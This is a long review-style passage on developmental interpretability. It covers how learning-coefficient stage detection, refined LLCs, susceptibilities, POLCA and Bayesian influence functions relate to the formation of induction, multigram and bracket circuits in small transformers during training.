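The end of the first language stage matches a real change in the model most precisely. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions. They agreed most closely around step 900, where the model's score was within 0.3 nats of the best possible. Removing the model's information about position barely affected the loss before this boundary, but raised it by increasing amounts afterward. During the second stage, the model became much better at finishing common sequences of three or four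 tokens, such as the pieces of "Python" or "honorable".

The induction circuit formed next, during the third and fourth stages. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token throughout both stages. In the fourth, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose, and in-context learning improved along with them. Each training step used 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, so these two stages ran from about 0.7 to 1.7 billion tokens. That is earlier than the window Olsson and colleagues found, which suggests that researchers cannot assume stages will occur at the same token counts in a different training setup.

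The regression model first predicted zero for everything, which is the best guess without context because t is zero on average. It then learned to infer t from the examples. In the third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical sequences but became less reliable on unusually large inputs.

A plain loss curve would have shown some of this. Two of the regression model's four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are clearly visible in its loss. The LLC added more information in the language model, whose boundaries are harder to see in the loss. The two stages in which the induction circuit formed account for only 13 per cent of the total fall in loss.

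### Where the stages and structures do not match

For the last stage of each model, Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change that matched the boundaries. The language model's last stage covers two thirds of its training steps, and its loss fell nearly as much then as in the stage when induction heads formed. The regression model's last stage covers more than a third of training. Perhaps nothing distinct formed in these stages, or their metrics could not detect what did. The LLC estimates are also noisy late in training. For most of the language model's training, then, the signal did not help an interpreter decide where to look.

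The induction circuit also began to form before the stages that the table associates with it. Hoogland and colleagues used a composition score to measure how strongly a second-layer head's keys depend on what a first-layer head writes:

composition = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

The matrix W_OV describes what the first-layer head writes for each input, W_QK describes how the second-layer head compares positions, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the heads that later made up the induction circuit, this score began to rise in the second stage, before the model's outputs or the heads' attention patterns changed measurably. Someone who compared only the checkpoints at steps 6,500 and 17,000 would see the circuit start to work but miss this earlier rise.

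Some stages also contain several changes with no boundary between them. In the regression model's second stage, predictions late in the sequence at first got worse as early ones improved. The late predictions stopped improving at around step 23,000, while the early ones kept improving for the rest of training. The model's response to extremely large inputs changed between about steps 23,000 and 80,000, a period that includes the stage boundary at 40,000. The second stage has by far the largest rise in LLC of the ten stages, and a researcher who treated it as a single event would have combined several developments.

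The stages in which the LLC falls are the hardest to interpret. The language model's LLC fell while its previous-token heads were forming, although one might expect a new structure to make the model more complex. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but leave the question open. They also trained a one-layer model, which cannot form an induction circuit, and its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. A bump in the loss followed in both models, so neither a falling LLC nor a bump in the loss is specific to induction heads.

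The explanation is more concrete for the regression model. Before each component reads the residual stream, layer normalisation rescales the vector and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If one of these weights goes to zero, later weights that multiply the same entry can take any value without affecting the output. Each weight freed completely lowers the LLC by 1/2. During the third and fourth stages, a large fraction of the final layer's normalisation weights shrank towards zero, until the model read its answer from a handful of the stream's 64 dimensions. The weights shrank even though training used no weight decay.

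Strictly, this argument holds only if the weights reach zero, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know how much of the fall it explains. The free energy argument does not help explain the fall, because its leading terms predict only rises. An interpreter can therefore treat the falls as a sign that something has changed, but not yet as evidence for a particular kind of change.

### Other seeds, other measures and the cost

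Hoogland and colleagues trained each model from five random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. All five regression runs had the same five stages, with little variation. All five language runs had the first four stages, but in three of them the last stage split further. This comparison of loss and LLC curves shows that the stage boundaries recur, but not that the same structures form between them each time.

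The Hessian was a much poorer guide to stage boundaries in the regression model, the only model in which it was tested. Its trace and largest eigenvalues marked one of the four boundaries, fewer than the loss did. These curvature measures fell from about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise again at around step 120,000. This is probably because they depend mostly on the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply.

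Estimating the LLC at all the language model's checkpoints took about 200 GPU-hours, while training the model took about six. For the other seeds, Hoogland and colleagues ran fewer sampling chains, which reduced estimation to about two TPU-hours per run, compared with 1.5 for training. These estimates still recovered the first four stages, so the plateau rule did not need the original precision.

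### Attention heads that divide the work

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, researchers can see what the model is doing when its LLC falls. The paper's main model has one layer with two attention heads and no MLP, and sorts lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. To produce the next number, a head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copies it to the output.

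The model learns to sort within the first few hundred steps, as the loss drops and the LLC rises. Both curves then flatten, and the two heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads split the numbers between them, each handling its own blocks, while the loss falls a little further and the LLC falls too. The split also appeared without weight decay, though less cleanly. So a falling LLC can accompany a better and more orderly solution, which makes the falls in the regression model less puzzling.

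This is weaker evidence for automatic stage detection, because the researchers chose their boundaries partly by eye. They looked for changes of slope and turning points in several curves, and for visible changes in the heads. Because they used the heads' patterns to help choose the boundaries, comparing the boundaries with those patterns is not an independent test. The researchers also say that boundaries placed only at the curves' highest and lowest points would have missed the stage with overlapping heads. The plateau rule has a similar weakness, because it counts a stable arrangement that lasts for a while as a boundary instead of giving it its own stage.

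The LLC also missed some changes. In a model with three heads, one head switched at around step 5,900 from copying numbers to suppressing what the other two copied. Neither the LLC nor the loss on ordinary lists showed this switch, which appeared only in the loss on lists whose numbers were closer together. When the researchers enlarged the vocabulary to 202 tokens, the heads reorganised late in training with no drop in the LLC. In a one-head model, the LLC fell slightly, which an interpreter might have mistaken for a division of labour even though there was no second head to share the work.

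The training record was still useful for deciding what to investigate. On lists with closely spaced numbers, a two-head model first split the numbers between its heads, then abandoned this arrangement and ended with one head that copied and another that suppressed copying. To find out why, the researchers varied the gaps between neighbouring numbers. In one set of experiments, where the average gap stayed near 5, one head did nearly all the sorting when the gaps varied least. With more variation, the second head suppressed copying, and with still more, the heads split the numbers.

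A researcher with only the final weights would not have known that the heads had been arranged differently earlier in training. But the clue to this came from inspecting the heads at successive checkpoints as well as from the LLC, and both arrangements were already known. Callum McDougall had described the split in a trained sorting model, and he and others had found copy suppression in the language model GPT-2.

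### A general solution that does not last

A structure that forms during training may be absent from the finished model. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a larger regression model with 2.65 million weights. Each sequence has 16 examples, and the hidden vector t has eight numbers. Here t comes from a fixed set of M vectors, which the model can memorise. The smaller regression model could not have done this, because every training sequence had a new t.

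There are two good strategies for this task. The general one is ridge regression, which estimates t from the examples in the context and works for any vector:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X and Y contain the examples so far, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The specialised strategy takes an average of the M memorised vectors, and weights each vector t_m in proportion to

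exp(−Σ (y_j − t_m · x_j)² / 2σ²)

so that the vectors that best fit the examples count most. The specialised strategy has the lower loss on the training distribution, but it fails on vectors outside the set.

Carroll and colleagues trained models with values of M from 1 to 32,768, and also with an unlimited supply of vectors. By the end of training, models with M up to 128 behaved like the specialised strategy, while those with M of 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. When M was between 16 and 128, the loss on new vectors first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, as the models shifted from the general solution to the specialised one.

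The turn was also visible in the models' predictions on familiar vectors. Carroll and colleagues recorded every checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction roughly separated the two strategies, and the paths of models with intermediate M bent towards ridge regression before turning away. The method doesn't require a description of either strategy, but the researchers needed both descriptions to interpret the bend. The first two directions captured only 27.5 per cent of the variation.

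The proposed explanation for the turn is the same trade-off between loss and complexity that governs the Bayesian posterior. When M is small, the specialised solution is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the model should go straight to it. As M grows, the specialised solution has more to store and its accuracy advantage shrinks. For intermediate M, the model should therefore learn the simpler ridge solution first and the more accurate specialised one later. The measurements mostly fit this explanation. The estimated LLC of models that end up specialised rises with M, and it exceeds that of the ridge solution from roughly the values of M where the temporary ridge solution starts to appear.

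Two results fit the theory less well. The LLC of the specialised models stopped rising once M exceeded 32, perhaps because they had memorised the vectors only approximately. The theory also predicts that models will eventually move away from ridge regression for every finite M, but models with M above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues cannot say whether these models lacked capacity or training time, or whether SGD differs from Bayesian learning here. The LLC estimates in this argument also come from fully trained models, so they do not test whether a boundary drawn from an LLC curve would have fallen at the turn.

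An interpreter who chose the checkpoint with the best performance on new vectors could reverse-engineer a general algorithm that the finished model no longer follows. The evidence is also limited to the model's predictions, and Carroll and colleagues leave the question of what the weights compute to future work.

### What a match in time can establish

Testing a detector on known structures is informative because the detector can fail. If the induction circuit had formed in the middle of a long LLC plateau, that would have been strong evidence against the plateau rule. Instead, the rule placed boundaries near most of the large changes in two quite different transformers. The match is imprecise in places. The previous-token scores rose over two stages, and a change that lasts this long will overlap with some boundary wherever the boundaries are placed. A useful control would be to place the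 same number of boundaries at random on a logarithmic time scale and count how many of the known changes they matched.

Even if the detected stages matched real changes perfectly, that would not show that the boundaries help anyone find a mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues looked for previous-token heads and induction heads using scores that earlier researchers had designed for them. The shrinking normalisation weights are the closest to an exception, since they are not part of an established circuit, but their role is still unclear.

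For the induction circuit, the LLC of the whole model identifies a window of 10,500 steps but does not single out any of the 16 heads. In a model this small, a researcher could test all 64 pairs of first- and second-layer heads in the final checkpoint, probably with less compute than the LLC curve requires. To measure the benefit of stage detection directly, one could give some researchers the checkpoints at the detected boundaries, others the same number of checkpoints at regular intervals, and others only the final model. All three groups would have to look for a mechanism that none of them already knew, and the experiment would record how long each group took to find it.

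## Has stage detection led to mechanisms nobody had described?

Finding a mechanism that nobody had described is the strictest test of stage detection. Researchers have to begin the search because of the signal, then confirm what they find by intervening on the model. The closest case so far comes from the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages.

### Measuring one component on one kind of data

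To locate changes as well as date them, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC covers a single component. It holds all the other weights at their checkpoint values and measures low-loss volume using only the component's own weights, V. The data-refined LLC computes the loss on a chosen distribution of data, q′, in place of the training data. Researchers can apply both restrictions at once:

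λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0

Here vol(ε) is the volume of nearby settings of V whose loss on q′ is within ε of the checkpoint's. The sampler estimates this number by varying only the weights in V and computing gradients on data from q′.

The refined LLCs of separate components do not sum to the LLC of those components together. If the loss is (u + v)², each weight has an LLC of 1/2 while the other stays fixed, but the pair also has an LLC of only 1/2, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The definition also requires the checkpoint to be at a minimum of the loss, which is already unlikely in the middle of training and even less likely when the data is changed. Wang and colleagues concede that they cannot check this condition, and they trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

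They estimated weight-refined LLCs for all 16 attention heads throughout training. The curves started out similar, then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions: previous-token heads, induction heads, a head that attends to the current token, and "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, not necessarily adjacent, such as "neither" followed later by "nor". Among the multigram heads in the second layer, those with higher LLCs had memorised more of these sequences.

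The two induction heads had almost identical weight-refined LLCs by the end of training, but when the LLCs were measured on computer code, one head had a clearly higher value. The team predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, then removed each head in turn. The model's predictions that suffered most without that head tended to involve punctuation and special characters. The curves also suggested that the other induction head had formed several thousand steps earlier, and measurements of in-context learning with one head removed supported this. These findings were new, but induction heads were already a known mechanism.

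### The multigram circuit

A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in different layers to work together. The two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model in the early stages of training, and the two begin to diverge around the third stage. Wang and colleagues reasoned that cooperation between the layers would probably start then, and guessed that it would displace some of the simpler patterns the heads had already learned.

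To test this guess, they trained a separate one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data for a refined LLC. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two-layer model's predictions are from the one-layer model's. Since a one-layer model captures only simple patterns, this LLC indicates how much of the information in a head concerns those patterns.

Early in training, these curves resembled the ordinary weight-refined ones. They diverged around the third stage, when the values for the first-layer multigram heads began to fall and those for the second-layer heads rose. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads also showed large relative falls, which made sense because they were taking on other functions. The fall in the first-layer multigram heads was surprising because removing them harmed mainly multigram predictions throughout training.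 Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were losing simple patterns because they had started passing information to the second layer.

From here they relied on ordinary circuit analysis. In a mean ablation, researchers replace a head's output with its average over many texts and see which predictions get worse. The team label each head as layer:head, counting from zero, so head 1:5 is in the second layer. At the end of training, 98 per cent of the predictions that depended most on head 1:5 were closing brackets, quotation marks or similar symbols. Head 0:7 affected the same kinds of prediction, but at step 8,500 it had been completing words such as "transactions" and "Fitzgerald". Other functions had moved between layers too. Head 0:0 at first predicted "ago" in phrases like "one year ago", but by the end head 1:0 did this instead.

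Two heads can do the same job without being connected, so the team tested for a connection with path patching, which isolates one route through a model. They ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded head 1:5's resulting output, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. On sentences with nested brackets, the loss rose, and the effect appeared when the team had predicted. On sentences with unnested brackets, the same procedure raised the loss somewhat during the fourth stage but very little by the end of training. Head 1:5 can therefore close unnested brackets with little input from the first-layer heads but needs that input for nested ones.

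The weights gave further support. Composition scores between the multigram heads in the two layers fell during the second stage, then rose together during the fourth.

Wang and colleagues were, as far as they know, the first to find a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language. They identified the heads and showed that one depends on the others, but they did not explain what the first-layer heads write or how head 1:5 uses this to choose the right bracket. They also did not compare the circuit with the bracket-matching algorithms that theorists have written for transformers.

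| Step in the discovery | Method | Contribution of the training record |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a period to examine | Comparison with a one-layer model | The third stage |
| Suspect particular heads | Data-refined LLC curves | The first-layer multigram heads |
| Find out what the heads do | Mean ablation | The change in head 0:7's job |
| Test the connection | Path patching | The date when the dependence began |
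| Look for support in the weights | Composition scores | The fall and later rise |

The refined LLC curves for individual heads mattered much more than the stage boundaries. The team began the search because those curves surprised them, and the boundaries helped them choose a period and an early checkpoint for comparison.

The discovery might also have been possible without either. Ablation in the final checkpoint is enough to show that heads 0:7 and 1:5 handle the same brackets, which would be a good reason to test whether one feeds the other. The training record led to a new circuit, but there is no evidence that it was the only or quickest way to find it.

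### Grouping data by the shape of its learning curve

Researchers also have to decide which data to study. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that models go through many abrupt changes that a single loss curve hides. If each group of examples has its own S-shaped loss curve, and the drops come at different times, the average curve can look smooth.

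Plotting a separate loss curve for every token solves only part of this problem, because predicting one token may require several skills that the model learns at different times. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each token's loss as well. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), has three steps:

1. Choose directions in weight space. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions already chosen. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run, since these probably reflect oscillation.
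2. Divide each token's loss change among the directions. Between one checkpoint and the next, the share of direction b in the loss change of token x is approximately (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b). A small correction accounts for curvature. Adding up these shares over time gives the token a separate "projected loss" curve for each direction.
3. Cluster the curves. For each direction, drop the tokens whose projected loss rises, then group the remaining tokens whose curves have similar shapes. The clustering algorithm may leave unusual tokens ungrouped.

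A token can belong to different groups along different directions. This is how the method separates skills that affect the same prediction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer has a distinctive loss curve, so clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions. Carrying, as when 7 + 5 adds one to the next column, was a harder target. They scored each method by its "carry homogeneity", the largest share of carries in any one cluster. They also counted clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that the sharpest bend in the curves came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened.

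| What the clusters use | Maximum carry homogeneity | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss change from individual weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with its usual directions | 0.973 | 35.5% |

With random digits, slightly under half of the sums carry into the tens or hundreds column, so a score of 0.514 is close to chance. POLCA's best cluster consisted almost entirely of carries and contained 74 per cent of the carries that the algorithm had grouped.

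The random directions, which serve as a control, reached a homogeneity of 0.902, so much of the improvement did not depend on choosing directions of steep curvature. Part of it may come from having more attempts, since POLCA produces a set of clusters for each of up to 50 directions and the table reports the best, while ordinary loss curves provide only one set. The choice of directions mattered much more for late changes. However, the rule for dating a breakthrough selects the sharpest bend in any curve, even a gentle one, so the 35.5 per cent may include late bends that were not sudden.

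Carrying was not a discovery either, because the researchers already knew about it and used it to label the data. Their second experiment was closer to a real search. They trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens, starting with 30 directions. They discarded four, and 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster that they could describe with a simple grammatical label.

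One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved the opposite way from similar-looking phrases, such as items in lists. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only a simple skill (continuing nouns that span several tokens) and no breakthroughs except very early ones. The researchers labelled the groups by using software that tags parts of speech and then checking typical examples by hand, which favoured grammatical patterns. They do not report how often random groups of tokens would get equally simple labels.

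These clusters suggest what a model may have learned to distinguish, but they are not mechanisms. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that the directions should also help locate a breakthrough in the weights. However, each direction can involve weights throughout the model, and they did not trace any cluster to particular heads or test one with an ablation. POLCA gives an interpreter a set of examples on which to begin circuit analysis, if checkpoints were saved close together.

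### Susceptibilities and the "spacing fin"

Refined LLCs start from a component, while POLCA starts from data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measurement that relates components to data, called a susceptibility. It describes how a component would respond if a particular kind of data became slightly more common in training.

Suppose a small fraction h of the training data is replaced with extra copies of one prediction, token y after context x. This changes the loss, and with it the distribution of weights around the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average loss increase from varying component C changes with h, scaled by a constant. A standard identity from statistical physics makes it possible to calculate this rate without changing the data at all:

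χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

Here φ_C is the rise in the overall loss L when only the weights in C move, ℓ_xy is the loss on the chosen prediction, and the covariance is over weights sampled near the checkpoint. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on this prediction, so the head probably supports it, while a positive value suggests that the head works against it. Up to a constant, the susceptibility χ is the rate at which the component's refined LLC changes as the data shift.

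Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the same small language model on a large sample of tokens, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The strongest pattern separated the starts of words from their ends and involved all the heads. The second strongest separated the heads of the induction circuit and the current-token head from all the other heads. This split appeared in all four models the team trained from different random seeds.

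The result supports the method, but recovering a known circuit is easier than finding a new one. The pattern associated with the induction circuit accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, so someone without a list of induction heads would have had less reason to single it out. A third, weaker pattern included the bracket heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5. This adds some support for the multigram circuit, although the model and the sampling method were largely the same as before.

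Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities to look for something new. They represented each token by 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted the tokens using UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together. They made these plots at the ends of four of the five stages, so the stage boundaries determined which checkpoints they examined.

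As the induction circuit formed, the cloud thickened and repeated sequences separated from other text. The next most obvious change involved spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks. By step 9,000, some of these had split off from the main cloud. They later rejoined it as a projection that the researchers call the "spacing fin". Tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, and those farther out follow more of them on average. Some tokens at the edge follow hundreds of spaces.

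Several results suggested that the fin was more than an artifact of the UMAP plot. The early split remained when the researchers changed UMAP's main setting. The average susceptibilities, which do not depend on UMAP, also varied with the number of preceding spaces. The cloud's overall shape and development were similar in all four seeds.

Nobody had noticed this structure before, and no one had designed a score to find it, so in that respect it is a better example of discovery than the multigram circuit. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how it operates. They suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, possibly using many heads. The response could also change gradually without a counter, because a long run of spaces makes another space easier to predict. An investigation could start with head 0:0, which was spreading its attention over earlier spaces at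 about step 8,500 in the 2024 study. Establishing a mechanism would require identifying the heads involved and showing that interfering with them changes how the model handles runs of different lengths.

Later work produced many more candidates but did not use stages. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in the final checkpoint of Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights. They linked tokens with similar susceptibilities into a network and found 510 clusters, which are groups with many internal links and few external ones. For example, asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks used for formatting. Several letters shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign.

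A language model labelled these clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their tokens. As with POLCA, an interpretable group of tokens shows that the model under study responds to a pattern but doesn't identify the circuit behind that response.

### How much searching the signals saved

The multigram circuit and the spacing fin show that training records can prompt new findings. Whether using the records saves work depends on what the same researchers could have found with only the final model and the same amount of computation.

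The two stages in which the induction circuit forms take up 21 per cent of the small language model's training. Skipping the other 79 per cent doesn't reduce the work by that much, because an interpreter never has to inspect every step. An interpreter who already has a score for a structure can find when it formed by binary search, which takes about nine measurements for 500 checkpoints if the structure forms once and stays. The stage signal is therefore useful mainly to someone who does not yet have such a score.

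Refined LLCs can narrow down which heads to study as well as when in training to study them, but they take a lot of compute for a model with only 16 heads. In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues took 800 sampling steps per head at each checkpoint. If a sampling step takes as much compute as three ordinary runs of the model on a batch of text, one checkpoint requires the equivalent of about 38,000 runs. With the same compute, a researcher could ablate every head and each of the 120 pairs of heads, and test each ablation on about 280 batches.

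In larger models, refined LLCs could save more compute than they use if they reliably picked out a few heads to test. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads, while the compute needed for refined LLCs grows only in proportion to the number of heads. But practical circuit searches do not test every pair either, so they are a better comparison than exhaustive testing.

Wang and colleagues compared refined LLCs with several kinds of ablation throughout training. Ablation generally took less compute. Head 0:0 stood out more in the ablation scores, while one induction head and the current-token head were clearer in the refined LLCs. At the end of training, the two approaches ranked the heads in nearly the same order when the ablation replaced each head's output with its output on a different text. The researchers say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from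 the heads' final LLCs alone, which is a reason to use the whole curve but does not show that the curve was a less compute-intensive way to learn what the heads did.

Susceptibilities take even more compute to calculate. Baker and colleagues used 200 GPU-hours per model for the final checkpoints of four small models, compared with about six GPU-hours to train one. They spent about $5,000 to calculate susceptibilities for all 384 heads at a single checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion weights. They point out that circuit discovery by ablation also has to run the model repeatedly for each component, but it does not need the sampling.

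Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters, or 50.8 per cent. The autoencoders were trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M, and several features can be active on one token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster. Autoencoders would therefore not necessarily miss the unmatched clusters. The comparison measures overlap, not which method finds more for the same effort.

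None of these papers compares a developmental method with ablation, sparse autoencoders or automated circuit discovery given equal resources, so it is unknown whether the developmental signals reduced the searching needed, or by how much.

Ordinary methods can find circuits of this kind. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, identified a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B without using measurements of the loss landscape. They removed each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs in turn, then restored components to a heavily ablated model until it recovered most of its preference for the correct bracket. After further tests, they assigned roles to 26 components. When they removed the information that these components seemed to use to track open brackets, accuracy on closing brackets fell from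 61 to 15 per cent. Removing the same amount of random information had almost no effect.

Ji and colleagues chose to study brackets before they began, an advantage that someone looking for unknown mechanisms lacks. Circuit analysis generally starts with a behaviour to explain. Developmental signals may be most valuable before that, when an interpreter doesn't know which behaviours deserve an explanation. The spacing fin is a good example, since few people would have thought to ask how a model handles hundreds of consecutive spaces.

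### What a quiet period means

An interpreter who uses stage detection to guide a search may also miss changes by skipping the periods without a signal. Hoogland and colleagues expect the whole-model LLC to show only large changes, so a flat stretch does not rule out smaller ones. Opposite changes in different components can also partly cancel. In the multigram study, information about simple patterns fell in some heads and rose in others during the same stage.

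The original analysis found nothing to match the long last stage of the small language model, but more detailed measurements showed changes there. Early in the stage, the connection between the current-token head and the second-layer multigram heads weakened sharply, after strengthening just as sharply at the end of the previous stage. Head 0:0 settled into its final role only during this stage. The spacing fin, which was attached to the main cloud at one end by step 17,500, joined it at the other end later.

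POLCA's late bends in the addition model support the same conclusion about a flat loss curve. However, a bend in a projected curve does not always mean that the model suddenly improved. A token's loss could fall by 0.3 along one direction while rising by 0.3 along another, leaving the model's prediction no better than before. An interpreter who finds such a bend should check whether the model's behaviour changed too.

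Even refined measurements can miss a mechanism as it grows. The losses w² and 100w² both have an LLC of 1/2, although moving w away from 0 by the same amount raises the second loss 100 times as much. A component can therefore become much more important to a model without its LLC changing, as long as the number of directions that affect the loss stays the same.

At all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues calculated an LLC-like count of the directions in each component's weights that affected bracket predictions. They then compared changes in this count with changes in the effect of removing the component. The typical correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit, which an interpreter would most want to find. They attribute the low correlation to the circuit's components growing stronger along directions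 that already mattered. The count uses a quadratic approximation to the loss, and the result comes from one model and one artificial task, so the correlation may differ elsewhere.

Stage detection can also miss changes in components that do the same job. The eight attention heads in the model's first layer could largely replace one another, so removing all of them together did far more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. Ji and colleagues also measured how steeply the loss curved for each head. The sum of these measurements followed the heads' separate effects over training, but changes in the sum had almost no correlation (0.03) with changes in the heads' joint effect. To show that an ability did not form during a quiet period, a researcher has to test for it directly at checkpoints across the period and remove components in groups as well as one at a time.

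## Does changing training during a detected stage change what forms?

If a model builds a structure during a developmental stage, changing the data or weights during that stage should affect the structure more than making the same change at another time. Researchers can test this by training copies of the model that differ only in when the change happens.

Checkpoints alone cannot show whether one change during training depends on another, because two changes that appear together may share a cause. Ablating a part of the finished model shows what the model relies on now, which may differ from what it needed in order to learn. Correlations can also miss a real dependence. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 differently seeded training runs of BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words in a text. The versions whose attention followed grammatical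 structure most closely were no better at judging grammar, but suppressing this kind of attention during training made grammatical judgement worse.

### How one example affects another during training

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, wanted to know when in training each example matters most. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how the loss on example j would change if example i had slightly more weight in training. It uses the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist when the loss is flat in some directions. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) avoids the inverse:

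BIF(i, j) = −Cov[ℓ_i(w), ℓ_j(w)]

Here ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the losses on the two examples, and the covariance is over weights w drawn from the posterior. Giving example i more weight moves probability away from weights with high loss on i. If those weights also have high loss on j, the average loss on j falls. A negative BIF therefore means i helps the model with j, and a positive one means i interferes. In practice, Lee and colleagues sample weights near a checkpoint, much as for the LLC, so they can calculate the BIF at any point in training. Susceptibilities are the same kind of covariance, but with the effect of perturbing a component in place of the loss on j.

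The BIF should peak at a Bayesian phase transition. Suppose the posterior is split between two solutions, with probability π on the first and 1 − π on the second. The covariance is then the average covariance within each solution, plus

π(1 − π) · (difference in average ℓ_i) · (difference in average ℓ_j)

where each difference is between the two solutions. If the second solution lowers the loss on both examples by 2 nats, this extra term is 1 when the posterior is evenly split, but only 0.04 when one solution has 99 per cent of the probability. If the second solution instead lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative, so the BIF can change sign during the transition. The largest peaks belong to the examples on which the solutions differ most. An interpreter could therefore learn from the BIF which data to study as well as when.

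A peak in influence does not prove a Bayesian transition, for two reasons. First, the derivation assumes that the samples cover both solutions, but the sampler's spring keeps them near one checkpoint. Second, a peak does not require two solutions. For a small linear network, Lee and colleagues also derived influence from the equations of gradient descent, without a posterior, and it still peaked. Giving an example extra weight makes the S-shaped learning curve rise slightly earlier, and the original and shifted curves differ most where they are steepest, so influence peaks there.

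That network learns the features of eight plants and animals. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. The dog example helps the network learn about the sparrow while the network is separating animals from plants, but interferes once the network starts separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern, but some of the agreement arises because Lee and colleagues displayed the BIF with the sampler settings that best matched the retraining.

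They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it harmed predictions about the cat most at around pass 3,000 and helped them most at around pass 6,000, close to the two extremes of the BIF. Because they measured the loss only while the dog was missing, this experiment shows when the network was sensitive to the example, but not whether a brief removal had a lasting effect.

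### The same kind of text at different times

In the most direct test in a language model, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million weights on natural text for 15,000 steps. In further runs, they multiplied the loss on "induction tokens" by four for 500 steps, starting at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. An induction token is one that follows the same token as it did earlier in the text. Every run had the same starting weights and the same data in the same order.

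In the unmodified run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000, and the strongest head's score peaked at about step 9,000. The earliest windows delayed the heads or stopped them from forming properly. The window at step 2,000 had little effect on when they formed. Later windows made them form sooner. In the runs with windows at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the score rose sharply during the window itself, and heads appeared as early as step 5,000.

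The BIF between induction tokens in the unmodified run matched this pattern. It fell slowly for about 2,000 steps and then quickly, and extra weight on these tokens helped only once the quick fall had begun.

This is good evidence that the same kind of data can help or hinder a structure depending on when the model sees it. It is weaker evidence about detected stages, because Lee and colleagues compared their windows with the BIF, not with boundaries from an LLC curve. Their last window closed at step 5,500, before the heads formed in the unmodified run, so they did not test whether the model's sensitivity changed during or after the visible rise. They describe one run for each window and no control run with extra weight on other tokens, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from disturbing training in general.

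It is also unclear why the early windows did harm. A model without the first parts of an induction circuit may be able to reduce its loss on repeated pairs only by memorising which tokens commonly go together. Extra weight on those pairs would then strengthen memorisation, which competes with the induction circuit. Looking inside the delayed models could test this.

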